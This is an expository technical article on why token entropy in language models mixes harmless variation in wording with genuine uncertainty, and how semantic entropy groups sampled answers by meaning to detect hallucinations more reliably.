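# Separating harmless high-entropy tokens from genuine uncertainty in error monitors for language models

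## What does token entropy tell an error monitor?

An error monitor for a language model automatically scores the model's output, or parts of it, for the risk of being wrong. A language model writes text piece by piece, and at each step it gives a probability to every piece that could come next. Many monitors use these probabilities, giving a low risk score when nearly all the probability is on one candidate and a higher score when it is spread over many.

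Token entropy can help detect errors to a degree, because a model that lacks a fact often spreads its probability over several guesses. But the probability also spreads when only the wording is undecided. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, describe a model that could answer either "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital". They write that such a model is "not uncertain in any important sense", but a monitor that uses only the model's probabilities will treat the choice of wording as uncertainty. Lexical freedom here means that several wordings or layouts would express the same content equally well. A harmless high-entropy token is one drawn from a spread-out distribution whose likely alternatives would leave the truth of the answer unchanged.

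### Tokens and their entropy

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model computes a number for every token in the vocabulary and rescales these numbers into probabilities that sum to one, called the next-token distribution. A decoding procedure then picks a token from this distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. The model then adds the new token to the text and computes a new distribution for the next position. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

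Token entropy measures how spread out the distribution is at one position $t$:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log_2 p_t(v)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Then $H_t = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 2 = 1.5$ bits. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 the entropy falls to about 0.16 bits, and with a single certain token it is zero. (Some papers use natural logarithms and report nats; one bit is about 0.69 nats.)

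The formula uses only the candidates' probabilities. If three other candidates had the same probabilities, the entropy would still be 1.5 bits, whether they were synonyms or rival dates for a battle. Claude Shannon, who introduced the measure in 1948, left meaning out on purpose. Niu and Zhang (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication*, quote his remark that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". That is right for sending a message down a wire, since "happy" and "joyful" are different strings and the receiver needs the one that the sender chose. An error monitor, however, does not need to distinguish between the two words.

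### Flags, false alarms and AUROC

A monitor that checks individual words can highlight those where $H_t$ is high. To score a whole answer, it has to combine many values, commonly by averaging over the tokens (*Semantic Energy*, 2025). According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), the usual practice is to set a threshold and flag whatever scores above it. In this literature, a hallucination is content that is factually wrong or that the given source does not support.

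Systems can respond to a flag in different ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) lists declining to answer, warning the user, and backing up the model with a search. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) adds asking the user to clarify the question and reviewing the reasoning. A person can also check the output, but this is expensive. Each response has a drawback, so it matters how often the monitor raises a false alarm by flagging a correct output. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more errors through.

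AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, rates a monitor without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random wrong output as riskier than a random correct one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose two wrong answers score 3.0 and 1.2, and two correct answers score 2.0 and 0.4. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. If the correct answer's score of 2.0 came entirely from a free choice of opening words, removing that contribution would lower its score to zero and raise the AUROC to 1.

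Lexical freedom lowers AUROC because it raises some scores more than others. Some correct answers have many natural wordings and others have only one, and the first group ends up ranked above real errors. Adding the same amount to every score would leave AUROC unchanged, since AUROC depends only on the ranking.

Even so, entropy that ignores meaning predicts errors better than chance, though with a good deal of noise. Farquhar and colleagues computed it from the length-adjusted probabilities of sampled answers, and its AUROC averaged 0.691 over 30 combinations of tasks and models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families.

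### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a choice that is neither

The standard classification divides uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain however much the model learned. Kang and colleagues' example of epistemic uncertainty is a model trained mostly on English that has to work in a language with few written resources. Their examples of aleatoric uncertainty include sensor noise, ambiguous phrases and questions with several valid responses.

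Epistemic uncertainty roughly means "I don't know", and aleatoric uncertainty roughly means "there is no single answer". The choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris" fits neither. The question has a single answer and the model knows it, but both wordings are correct, so knowing more geography would not settle the choice between them.

The formal definitions do classify the choice, though not very usefully. They use many hypothetical versions of the model, all compatible with the training data. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the versions' averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the versions' individual predictions, and the epistemic part is the remainder, which reflects disagreement between the versions. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, illustrate this with three models and three tokens.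 If each model gives every token a probability of one third, the averaged prediction and each individual prediction have 1.58 bits of entropy, so the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. If each model instead puts 0.98 on a different token, the averaged prediction stays the same, but each individual prediction has only 0.16 bits, so the other 1.42 bits are epistemic.

Several models may all spread their probability evenly over the same three tokens because the tokens are interchangeable synonyms, or because every model is guessing between the same three dates, which is ignorance in the ordinary sense. Both cases count as aleatoric, so the label does not show that the uncertainty is only about wording. A single fixed model has no other versions to disagree with, so all of its output entropy counts as aleatoric. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation*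 (2024) reaches this result for entropy over the meanings of a single model's outputs, so the label does not determine whether that entropy reflects ignorance. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) similarly argues that token entropy cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty because it ignores what the candidate tokens mean.

Comparing several models helps somewhat. In Xiao and Wang's tests on image captions, epistemic uncertainty correlated with hallucination at 0.27 to 0.36 across four captioning systems, and aleatoric uncertainty at 0.13 to 0.30. Neither correlation is high, and training several large language models to get a risk score is seldom affordable. Most work on lexical freedom uses a single model and divides its entropy in another way.

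### Suitable and unsuitable tokens

An early version of that division is also in Xiao and Wang's paper. At a given position, let $U$ be the set of tokens that would state something false and $S$ the set of all the others. The sum that defines token entropy then falls into two pieces:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in S} p_t(v)\log p_t(v) \;-\; \sum_{v \in U} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

The piece over $S$ comes from choosing among suitable tokens, so it reflects lexical freedom. The piece over $U$ comes from probability on unsuitable tokens, either because they are confusing in the context or because the model has not learned enough. Only the piece over $U$ bears directly on the chance of an error, which is the total probability of $U$.

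Xiao and Wang note that entropy and the chance of generating an unsuitable token need not have a monotonic relationship. If three suitable verbs each have a probability of one third, the entropy is 1.58 bits and the risk is zero. If a false token has a probability of 0.9 and a suitable one has 0.1, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, but the risk is 90%. The unsuitable tokens, $U$, contribute just 0.14 bits in the second case, because a nearly certain token adds little entropy even if it is false. The contribution from $U$ must therefore be near zero when the risk is near zero, but it can also be near zero when the risk is high. No entropy score will catch a confident error, which is a wrong answer that the model gives with high probability and repeats across samples.

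Xiao and Wang hand-labelled the verbs in 400 captions from each of the four captioning systems. In the system built on a transformer, the architecture of today's language models, 3% of the verbs with entropy up to 0.8 did not suit the image, compared with 44% of those with entropy above 4.0. Despite this strong trend, 56% of the verbs in the top band suited the image, as did between 69% and 78% in the other three systems. A monitor that flagged every verb above 4.0 would therefore have raised more false alarms than correct ones.

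The split is hard to use in practice for two reasons. First, someone has to decide which tokens belong to $U$. This set varies with the context, and Xiao and Wang call it hard to determine automatically. A monitor that had the list could do without entropy. Second, many tokens are neither true nor false when they appear. An answer that starts with "The", for example, can turn out to be correct or false. Truth is a property of the finished answer, which suggests applying the split to answers instead of tokens.

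### Entropy of meaning and entropy of wording

Let $Y$ be the full text of the model's answer to the prompt $x$, and $M$ its meaning. Assume that each text has exactly one meaning in the context of the question, so that $M$ is a function of $Y$. The chain rule for entropy lets us write the joint entropy of text and meaning in either order:

$$H(Y, M \mid x) = H(Y \mid x) + H(M \mid Y, x) = H(M \mid x) + H(Y \mid M, x)$$

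Whoever has the text has the meaning too, so $H(M \mid Y, x) = 0$. What remains is the identity on which most of the methods in this field rest, openly or not:

$$H(Y \mid x) = H(M \mid x) + H(Y \mid M, x)$$

Total entropy is the entropy of the meaning, $H(M \mid x)$, plus the entropy of the wording given the meaning, $H(Y \mid M, x)$. The first term is semantic entropy, which in practice has to be estimated by sampling answers and grouping those that have the same meaning. The second term is an average over the possible meanings.

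Entropy of meaning can never exceed total entropy, because entropy of wording is never negative. Niu and Zhang state this as a lemma and give an example with four messages of probability 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, whose entropy is 1.971 bits. If the first two messages are synonyms and so are the last two, the two meanings have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, with an entropy of 0.971 bits. The difference is exactly one bit, which is the entropy of a choice between two equally likely wordings.

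The assumption that each text has one meaning is a simplification. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* acknowledges that a text might belong to more than one group of meanings but follows Kuhn and colleagues in making the assumption. If some answers are ambiguous, $H(M \mid Y, x)$ is above zero and must be subtracted from the right-hand side. This correction is probably small for short factual answers.

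What ties the identity to token entropy is a theorem that Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*. Their experiments concern speech recognition, but the result holds for any model that writes token by token, provided that its total entropy is finite:

$$H(Y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{Y}\Big[\sum_{t} H_t\Big]$$

The proof uses the fact that the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For a fixed text before position $t$, the average of $-\log p$ over the possible next tokens is $H_t$. Averaging $H_t$ over all the texts that could come before position $t$, then summing over positions, gives the average $-\log p$ of the whole answer.

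If we sample an answer from the model and add up its token entropies, the sum is an unbiased estimate of $H(Y \mid x)$, which includes the entropy of wording. Dividing by the number of tokens changes the scale but doesn't remove it. The sum also includes uncertainty about when to stop. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) splits this sum into uncertainty about the length of the text and uncertainty about its content given the length. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) notes that token uncertainties "conflate" uncertainty over meaning with uncertainty over phrasing.

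Two hypothetical models each give four answers to "What is the capital of France?", with probability 0.25 per answer. The first model's answers are "Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital is Paris" and "France's capital is Paris". The second model's answers are "Paris", "Lyon", "Marseille" and "Nice". The table compares both models with a mixed case from Kuhn and colleagues, with that paper's values converted from nats to bits.

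| Answers | Total entropy (bits) | Entropy of meaning | Entropy of wording | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four wordings of "Paris", 0.25 each | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Four different cities, 0.25 each | 2 | 2 | 0 | 75% |
| "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 1.36 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 10% |

The first two models also look alike token by token. Suppose the four cities, like the four wordings, start with four different tokens. The first token then has an entropy of 2 bits in both models, and every later token is certain. A monitor with a threshold of 1 bit flags the first token of both. The flag is right three times in four for the model with four cities, but it is always a false alarm for the model with four wordings. Averaging entropy over tokens can also give different scores to correct answers from the same model. If each word is one token, "France's capital is Paris"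 scores 0.5 bits per token and "Paris" scores 2.

Real models show the same thing in milder form. Liang and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 3,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, using three models with seven or eight billion parameters. For 59% to 67% of the questions, depending on the model, the samples included different wordings of the same meaning. The entropy of wording was only weakly correlated with whether the model's answer was correct, so it is mostly noise as a warning of error, though perhaps not entirely. TriviaQA answers are usually a word or a short phrase, and paragraph-length answers have far more room for variation.

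## Where does harmless entropy arise in ordinary text?

In a paragraph-length answer, the model has almost no choice of wording at most positions, and its free choices cluster at a few kinds of position. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that in chains of reasoning, just over half of the tokens have an entropy below 0.01 and 20% exceed 0.672. Entropy tends to be lowest on tokens that finish a word or phrase and highest on tokens that connect one step to the next.

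### Openings

An answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" can begin with "The", "Canberra", "Australia's" or "It's". All four lead naturally to a correct answer, so entropy at this position is harmless if the model knows the capital.

Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, tested how much the first token affects the outcome in maths problems. They forced a model to start with each of its 20 most likely first tokens, then let it finish as usual. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.653 and the 20th about 0.000013. Yet it solved 87.7% of the problems when it started with the most likely token and 85.4% when it started with the 20th. Across nine pairings of model and dataset, the difference never exceeded 6.3 percentage points. These are averages, so changing the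 first token could still have turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. Still, most of the first-token entropy in these models looks harmless.

Some recent models have hardly any entropy at the opener. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma4-31B put 99.5% of its probability on one opener, which leaves less than 0.1 bits, whereas a distribution with 65.3% on its top token has at least 0.93 bits. The base version spread its probability more widely, but the choice of opener affected its accuracy, which fell from 70.0% with the first opener to 55.3% with the 20th.

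Entropy can also be high at the start of each new sentence. *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (da Luz, Brandão and colleagues, 2026) found some of the highest average entropies at "For", "Given", "Since", "First" and "According", and took these peaks as signs of the model's indecision about where to go next. That may be right in some cases, but a free choice between equivalent wordings would produce the same peak. For example, "Given that Ana has eight pens" and "Since Ana has eight pens" lead to the same sum. Telling the two explanations apart would require continuing the text from the alternative openings to an answer, as Kim and No did for first tokens.

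### Punctuation and the position after it

After "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a full stop is by far the most likely continuation, but almost anything can follow the full stop. So the full stop gets low entropy and the first word of the next sentence gets high entropy.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured entropy over the 20 most likely tokens at each position, using five reasoning models and three sets of maths and science questions. Entropy averaged 0.54 for word-like tokens, 0.24 for punctuation, markup and whitespace, 0.16 for mathematical symbols, and 0.05 for digits. Word-like tokens had the highest average in all 15 pairings of model and question set. A monitor that ignores punctuation in the hope of fewer false alarms therefore discards mostly low values, which raises its average score.

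Formatting can produce harmless entropy, sometimes at the same position where a monitor would check for uncertainty about the answer. Suppose that, after "The capital is", a model gives probability 0.5 to "Canberra" and 0.5 to the asterisks that would put "Canberra" in bold. The answer is Canberra either way, but the entropy is 1 bit, the same as if the model had split its probability evenly between "Canberra" and "Sydney".

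A paragraph break starts a new sentence and may also change the topic. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured entropy right after such breaks and everywhere else. They used four reasoning models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. They also took the 5% of positions with the highest entropy and counted how many lay within two tokens of a break. The last column of the table also gives the share expected by chance.

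| Model | Median entropy after a break | Median elsewhere | Breaks, share of all positions | Top 5% lying near a break | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.61 | 0.008 | 2.0% | 18% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 0.004 | 2.0% | 19% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 1.01 | 0.018 | 3.2% | 35% | 16% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.80 | 0.095 | 2.6% | 22% | 13% |

The most uncertain positions are about twice as common near breaks as they would be by chance (1.7 to 2.2 times). "Within two tokens" on either side makes a window of five positions around each break. If the windows don't overlap, they cover 10% to 16% of the text, so they would catch about that share of randomly scattered positions. Dividing 18% by 2.0% gives a ninefold enrichment, which is too high because the 2.0% counts only the breaks and not the positions around them.

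The medians also overstate the contrast for a score that adds or averages entropy across tokens. The median elsewhere is near zero because the typical token only finishes a word or phrase, but a minority of positions inside paragraphs also have high entropy. Mean entropy is two to three times as high after breaks (0.60 to 0.99) as elsewhere (0.27 to 0.41).

Jeon and colleagues overstate their finding when they conclude that "every boundary is a forking point", a place where the reasoning may turn in another direction. For Qwen3-4B, 18% of the top 5% is 0.9% of all positions, while breaks make up 2.0%. Even if each of those positions immediately followed a different break, more than half of the breaks would have no such position after them. By the same calculation, at most 42% to 55% of breaks could have one in the other three models.

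The table shows that paragraph breaks are a regular source of high token entropy, at least in failed attempts at hard maths problems. Because all of the measured attempts ended in a wrong answer, it can't show whether the entropy after these breaks is harmless or whether the breaks led to the errors.

### Articles, small words and synonyms

The words before a noun affect how many nouns could come next. In *First Logit Boosting*, Ha, Baek and So (2026) studied vision-language models, which take an image as well as text, and measured entropy where the model chose a noun in an image description. Entropy averaged 2.00 after "The" or "the", 2.43 after any other token and 3.19 after "A" or "a". This is probably because "the" often refers back to an object already mentioned, whereas "a" usually introduces a new one. After "a" in a description of a kitchen photo, the model could name a table, a kettle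 or a window, and all three may be in the photo.

Some of the extra entropy does signal a real risk of error. Ha and colleagues also counted nouns that matched the image and nouns for objects that were not in it. Among these, 5.8% of the nouns after "the" were hallucinated, compared with 22.5% of those after "a". When the experimenters raised the probability of "The" throughout generation, the share of hallucinated objects fell from 11.9% to 6.5%, so the choice of article can affect how likely the model is to mention an object that isn't there. A monitor that discounted all entropy around articles would therefore lose some information about errors.

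Other small words determine how much detail follows. "The first Moon landing took place" can continue with "in", as in "in July 1969", or "on", as in "on 20 July 1969". Both are correct, so a model that can produce the full date can still split its probability between the two prepositions without any uncertainty about the landing.

Synonyms compete for probability more directly. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC", which can express the same concept but have to share a fixed amount of probability. As with "Paris" and "It's Paris", the split adds entropy without changing the chance of an error. An even split also halves the top token's probability, so a monitor that uses only that probability has the same problem.

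### The order of facts

Consider the question "Which countries are permanent members of the UN Security Council?" There are five: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A model that knows them all could list them in any of 120 orders. If every order is equally likely, the answer has $\log_2 120 = 6.91$ bits of entropy from order alone. This entropy is spread over the positions where a country's name begins:

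$$\log_2 5 + \log_2 4 + \log_2 3 + \log_2 2 + \log_2 1 = 2.32 + 2 + 1.58 + 1 + 0 = 6.91$$

Real models produce some orders more often than others, so the figure would usually be lower. Order is still harder to deal with than synonyms, because "China" and "France" mean different things and would be rival answers to most questions. The distribution at the first name looks just like that of a model guessing which of five countries won a war. The alternatives are harmless here because the model will name the other countries later in the list.

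The same thing happens in prose. A short biography of Marie Curie can start with her birth in Warsaw, her research on radioactivity or her two Nobel Prizes. Here the model also chooses which facts to include, and some of them may never appear. (A method called claim-conditioned probability separates uncertainty about what to mention from uncertainty about whether it is true.)

### One word, several tokenisations

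A model's vocabulary usually allows more than one way to build the same word. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy vocabulary in which "cab" can be a single token, "c" and "ab", "ca" and "b", or three separate letters. If the model splits its probability between "cab" and "ca" followed by "b", token entropy rises even though the resulting text is the same.

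For most words this effect is tiny. Chirkova and colleagues compared the probability of a text under its default tokenisation with an estimate of its total probability under all tokenisations. They used GPT-2 and BLOOM, which are small and old by current standards. Including the other tokenisations usually changed the log-likelihood by less than 0.5%, and by at most 2%. In Wikipedia text, the default tokenisation had over 99.9% of the probability for about 90% of the words. It had less than half for 0.7% of them, which tended to be long, rare words such as "temnospondyls". A model is also likely to lack knowledge about rare names, so the effect could matter more to an error monitor than these averages suggest. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) found a commercial model that returned identical strings with different numbers of tokens,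 so the effect has not disappeared with newer models.

Splitting a word into tokens also affects where its entropy appears. Zhou and colleagues found that, in two-token words, the first token had an average entropy of 0.45 and the second 0.05. The first token more or less selects the word, and the second completes its spelling. A four-token name therefore tends to show the model's uncertainty at the first token, followed by three low values. When Zhou and colleagues left out the later tokens, the AUROC of average entropy for telling correct from incorrect answers to the same question rose by only 0.001.

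### How scoring rules carry the inflation

The usual score for a whole answer is its mean token entropy. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) uses a definition that gives every position equal weight. Other monitors sum the token entropies or take the largest.

Two invented answers show what can go wrong. A model answers one question correctly with "The capital of Australia is Canberra." and another incorrectly with "The capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty." The capital of Kazakhstan is Astana. If each word and the full stop count as one token, both answers have seven tokens. The model could have opened the first answer in many ways but was sure of the city, whereas it had little choice in how to open the second but was unsure of the city.

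| Answer | Opening (bits) | City | Other five tokens | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (correct) | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 each | 3.4 | 0.49 | 2.8 |
| Almaty (wrong) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 each | 2.5 | 0.36 | 1.5 |

All three rules rank the correct answer as riskier. Leaving out the opening token reverses the order under every rule. The correct answer then has a sum of 0.6, a mean of 0.10 and a maximum of 0.1, compared with 2.0, 0.33 and 1.5 for the other answer.

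A sum also grows with length, so four correct sentences like the one about Canberra would score 13.6 bits, more than five times the score of the single wrong sentence.

Taking the mean removes this penalty, but four such sentences would still score 0.49, because each has its own opening. One long sentence would dilute the entropy from the opening, but also the entropy from the error. If both answers had 70 tokens, with every additional token at 0.1 bits, the correct answer would have a mean of 0.139 and the wrong one 0.126, so the correct answer would still look riskier. The doubt about Almaty would add only 0.02 bits to the mean.

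Mean entropy also depends on the mix of tokens. Words have higher entropy than digits and symbols, so an explanation in prose tends to score higher than a calculation, whether or not either is right. Zhou and colleagues gave words, punctuation, symbols and digits equal weight in a related score, the gap in log-probability between the first and the 20th candidate. AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers to the same question rose by 0.009 to 0.023 in four of the five models and fell by 0.008 in the fifth. The mix of tokens therefore explains only a little of the misranking.

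Some monitors use the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. The length-normalised score is the average of $-\log_2 p$ over those tokens. Since the expected value of $-\log_2 p$ is the token entropy, lexical freedom inflates this score too, but the amount depends on which token the model wrote. Suppose "The" has a probability of 0.5 and twelve other openers share the rest equally, which gives the 2.8 bits of the Canberra example. An answer that opens with "The" gets 1 bit from that token, while an answer that opens with one of the others gets 4.6. In a seven-token answer, the opener therefore adds either 0.14 or 0.66 bits per token to the score, even though the model's knowledge of Australia is the same.

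When a monitor scores an answer by its maximum token entropy, a single free choice can decide the score. If each harmless sentence opening has an independent 5% chance of crossing the threshold, a 20-sentence answer has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Monitors that run during generation face the same risk. For example, da Luz and colleagues' system interrupts the model at the first token whose entropy reaches 3.0 bits, which amounts to a threshold on the maximum. It starts checking only after a minimum number of tokens, which excludes the opening of the answer, but later sentence openings can still trigger it.

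## How does grouping answers by meaning remove wording from the score?

Comparing finished answers often shows whether they differ in meaning or only in wording, which the probabilities at a single position can't show. Semantic entropy therefore groups answers by meaning. It counts "The capital is Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as one answer, so the choice between them adds nothing to the score.

### From ten answers to one score

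Kuhn and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues refined it a year later. It has three steps.

First, the monitor samples several answers. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten per question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but excluded the least likely tokens at each position. They also drew one answer at temperature 0.1, where the model nearly always picks its most probable token, and used the score to predict whether that answer was correct.

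Second, the monitor groups answers that entail each other. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, can check this. Entailment has to hold in both directions because a vague answer follows from a precise one. For example, "Queen Elizabeth II" entails "Queen Elizabeth", but the shorter name could also mean Elizabeth I. The model takes each answer together with the question, since "Canberra" on its own doesn't state anything. To save work, the monitor compares each new answer with just one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

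Third, the monitor adds up the probability of each group and computes the entropy of the totals. Suppose a model gives these ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?", all worded differently:

| Meaning | Sampled answers | Share | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Australia's capital is Canberra", "Canberra is the capital", "That would be Canberra" | 0.6 | 0.44 |
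| Sydney | "Sydney", "It's Sydney", "The capital is Sydney" | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" | 0.1 | 0.33 |

Without grouping, each string has a share of 0.1 and the entropy is $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. Any ten different strings would get the same score, even ten wordings of "Canberra". With grouping, the entropy is 1.30 bits, which reflects the model's genuine uncertainty between three cities. Grouping removes the other 2.03 bits, which are the entropy of wording given the meaning, $0.6\log_2 6 + 0.3\log_2 3$.

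### Counting answers or weighting them

The table uses the counting version of the method, also called discrete semantic entropy. The probability of a group $C$ is simply its share of the $n$ samples:

$$P(C) = \frac{n_C}{n}$$

The likelihood-weighted version uses the probability $p(s \mid x)$ that the model assigns to each sampled string:

$$P(C) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{\text{all sampled } s} p(s \mid x)}$$

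If the six Canberra strings have a total probability of 0.30 and the other two groups have 0.05 each, the sample covers 0.40 of the model's probability. Dividing each group's probability by 0.40 gives shares of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, which have an entropy of 1.06 bits.

In the last step, Kuhn and colleagues' original formula averaged $-\log P(C)$ over the groups with equal weight. A rare meaning therefore counts as much as a common one, which makes the formula a biased estimate of semantic entropy, although they called it unbiased. For groups with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it gives 1.93 bits, while the actual entropy is 1.30 bits. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by weighting each group by its probability.

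The weighted version also needs a correction for length, because a string's probability is the product of its token probabilities and shrinks with every token. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.51 and a seven-token answer 0.21, so a group of long answers weighs less than a group of short ones. Length normalisation replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.8 for both answers. The results are no longer true probabilities (six such answers would add up to 4.8), so dividing by the total becomes essential.

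Farquhar and colleagues concede that length normalisation has little theoretical basis, and it doesn't always help. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) tried it on twelve model-dataset pairs. It lowered AUROC in ten of them with two samples per question and raised it in eleven with five samples, though many of the differences were within the margin of error.

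Weighting answers by their probability also makes the score depend partly on wording again. Kuhn and colleagues write that semantic entropy "will still pay too much attention to non-keyword likelihoods", meaning the probabilities of words that don't matter to the answer. These would cancel out if the monitor could add up the probabilities of every possible wording of each meaning, but a sample contains only a few. Suppose a model is evenly split between Canberra and Sydney, and a sample of two has one answer for each. The Canberra answer starts with words of probability 0.5, and the Sydney answer with words of probability 0.05. If the rest of the two answers is equally probable, the weights are ten to one and the score is 0.44 bits, when it should be 1.

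Counting gives 1 bit here because it ignores token probabilities, so it also works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. But a very unlikely answer gets a full tenth of the weight if it turns up once in ten samples. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found the weighted version more robust in such cases, but on average the two gave very similar values and detected errors about equally well. Current software uses both. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, weights answers by likelihood and uses equal weights when the likelihoods are missing.

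### The first tests

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on four models from the OPT family, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA, which gives the model a passage to read first. With ten answers per question, the largest model's semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the ten answers had 3.89 different meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Just counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, but only 0.66 on CoQA.

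The advantage of grouping answers by meaning over length-normalised entropy, which ignores meaning, grew with the number of samples. Results were best at a temperature of 0.5, since lower temperatures made the answers too alike and higher ones made them less accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues extended the test to sentence-length answers from six models, on general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. They withheld the supporting passages to make the questions harder. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. Grouping therefore gave the wrong answer the higher entropy in about ten more of every 100 pairs of a wrong and a correct answer. Asking the model whether its own answer was true had an AUROC of 0.698.

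They claim success only for "confabulations", their word for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. If a model gives the same wrong answer in nearly every sample, the answers form one large group and the score is near zero. This problem may be common in current chat models. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that answers from models trained to follow instructions may vary little in meaning even when the models are uncertain.

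The method still works on somewhat newer models, at least for trivia. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.828 for Llama3-8B and 0.817 for Qwen3-14B on 500 TriviaQA questions. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the figures were 0.766 and 0.669 when the models couldn't read the passage. They fell to 0.614 and 0.533 when the models could read it, and 0.533 is barely better than chance.

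### Splitting long answers into claims

A paragraph makes many claims, and two sampled paragraphs rarely make exactly the same ones, so nearly every sample would form its own group. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't solve this. Farquhar and colleagues found that the new sentence might describe a person's family where the original described their profession. Grouping by meaning would count this as a difference, even though it arises because the model is free to state facts in any order.

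They therefore turned claims into questions. Their test material was a set of biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model splits the biography into separate factual claims. There were 150 in total, and the researchers judged 45 of them false.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer.
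3. GPT-4 answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The monitor groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning and computes the entropy by counting.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

For the claim "She was born in Warsaw", one question might be "Where was she born?". If the three new answers are "Warsaw", "Warsaw" and "Kraków", and the original "Warsaw" is counted with them, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. The question fixes the subject and the request for brevity limits the wording, so much of the variation in wording is removed before the answers are grouped.

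This procedure had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, either directly or after showing it the new answers. Most of its errors came from questions that did not ask about the claim's main point. It also takes a lot of computation, because each claim needs 18 new answers. A biography of about 440 characters had about seven claims, so checking one took about 130 short answers.

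*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a variant that needs less computation: it resamples the whole response 25 times and reuses those samples for every claim. An NLI model classifies each sample as entailing the claim, contradicting it or being neutral, and the score is the entropy over these three outcomes. This brings back part of the problem, because if half of the samples state a fact and the other half leave it out, the score is 1 bit even if the model has no uncertainty about the fact. The score also doesn't distinguish a claim that all 25 samples contradict from one that all 25 support, since both score zero.

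### The cost of sampling

The model has to write many answers to score even a single short one. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) puts the overhead at five to ten times the compute of ordinary generation. Ten answers also form 45 pairs to compare, although Kuhn and colleagues considered this extra computation minor because their NLI model was much smaller than the language model.

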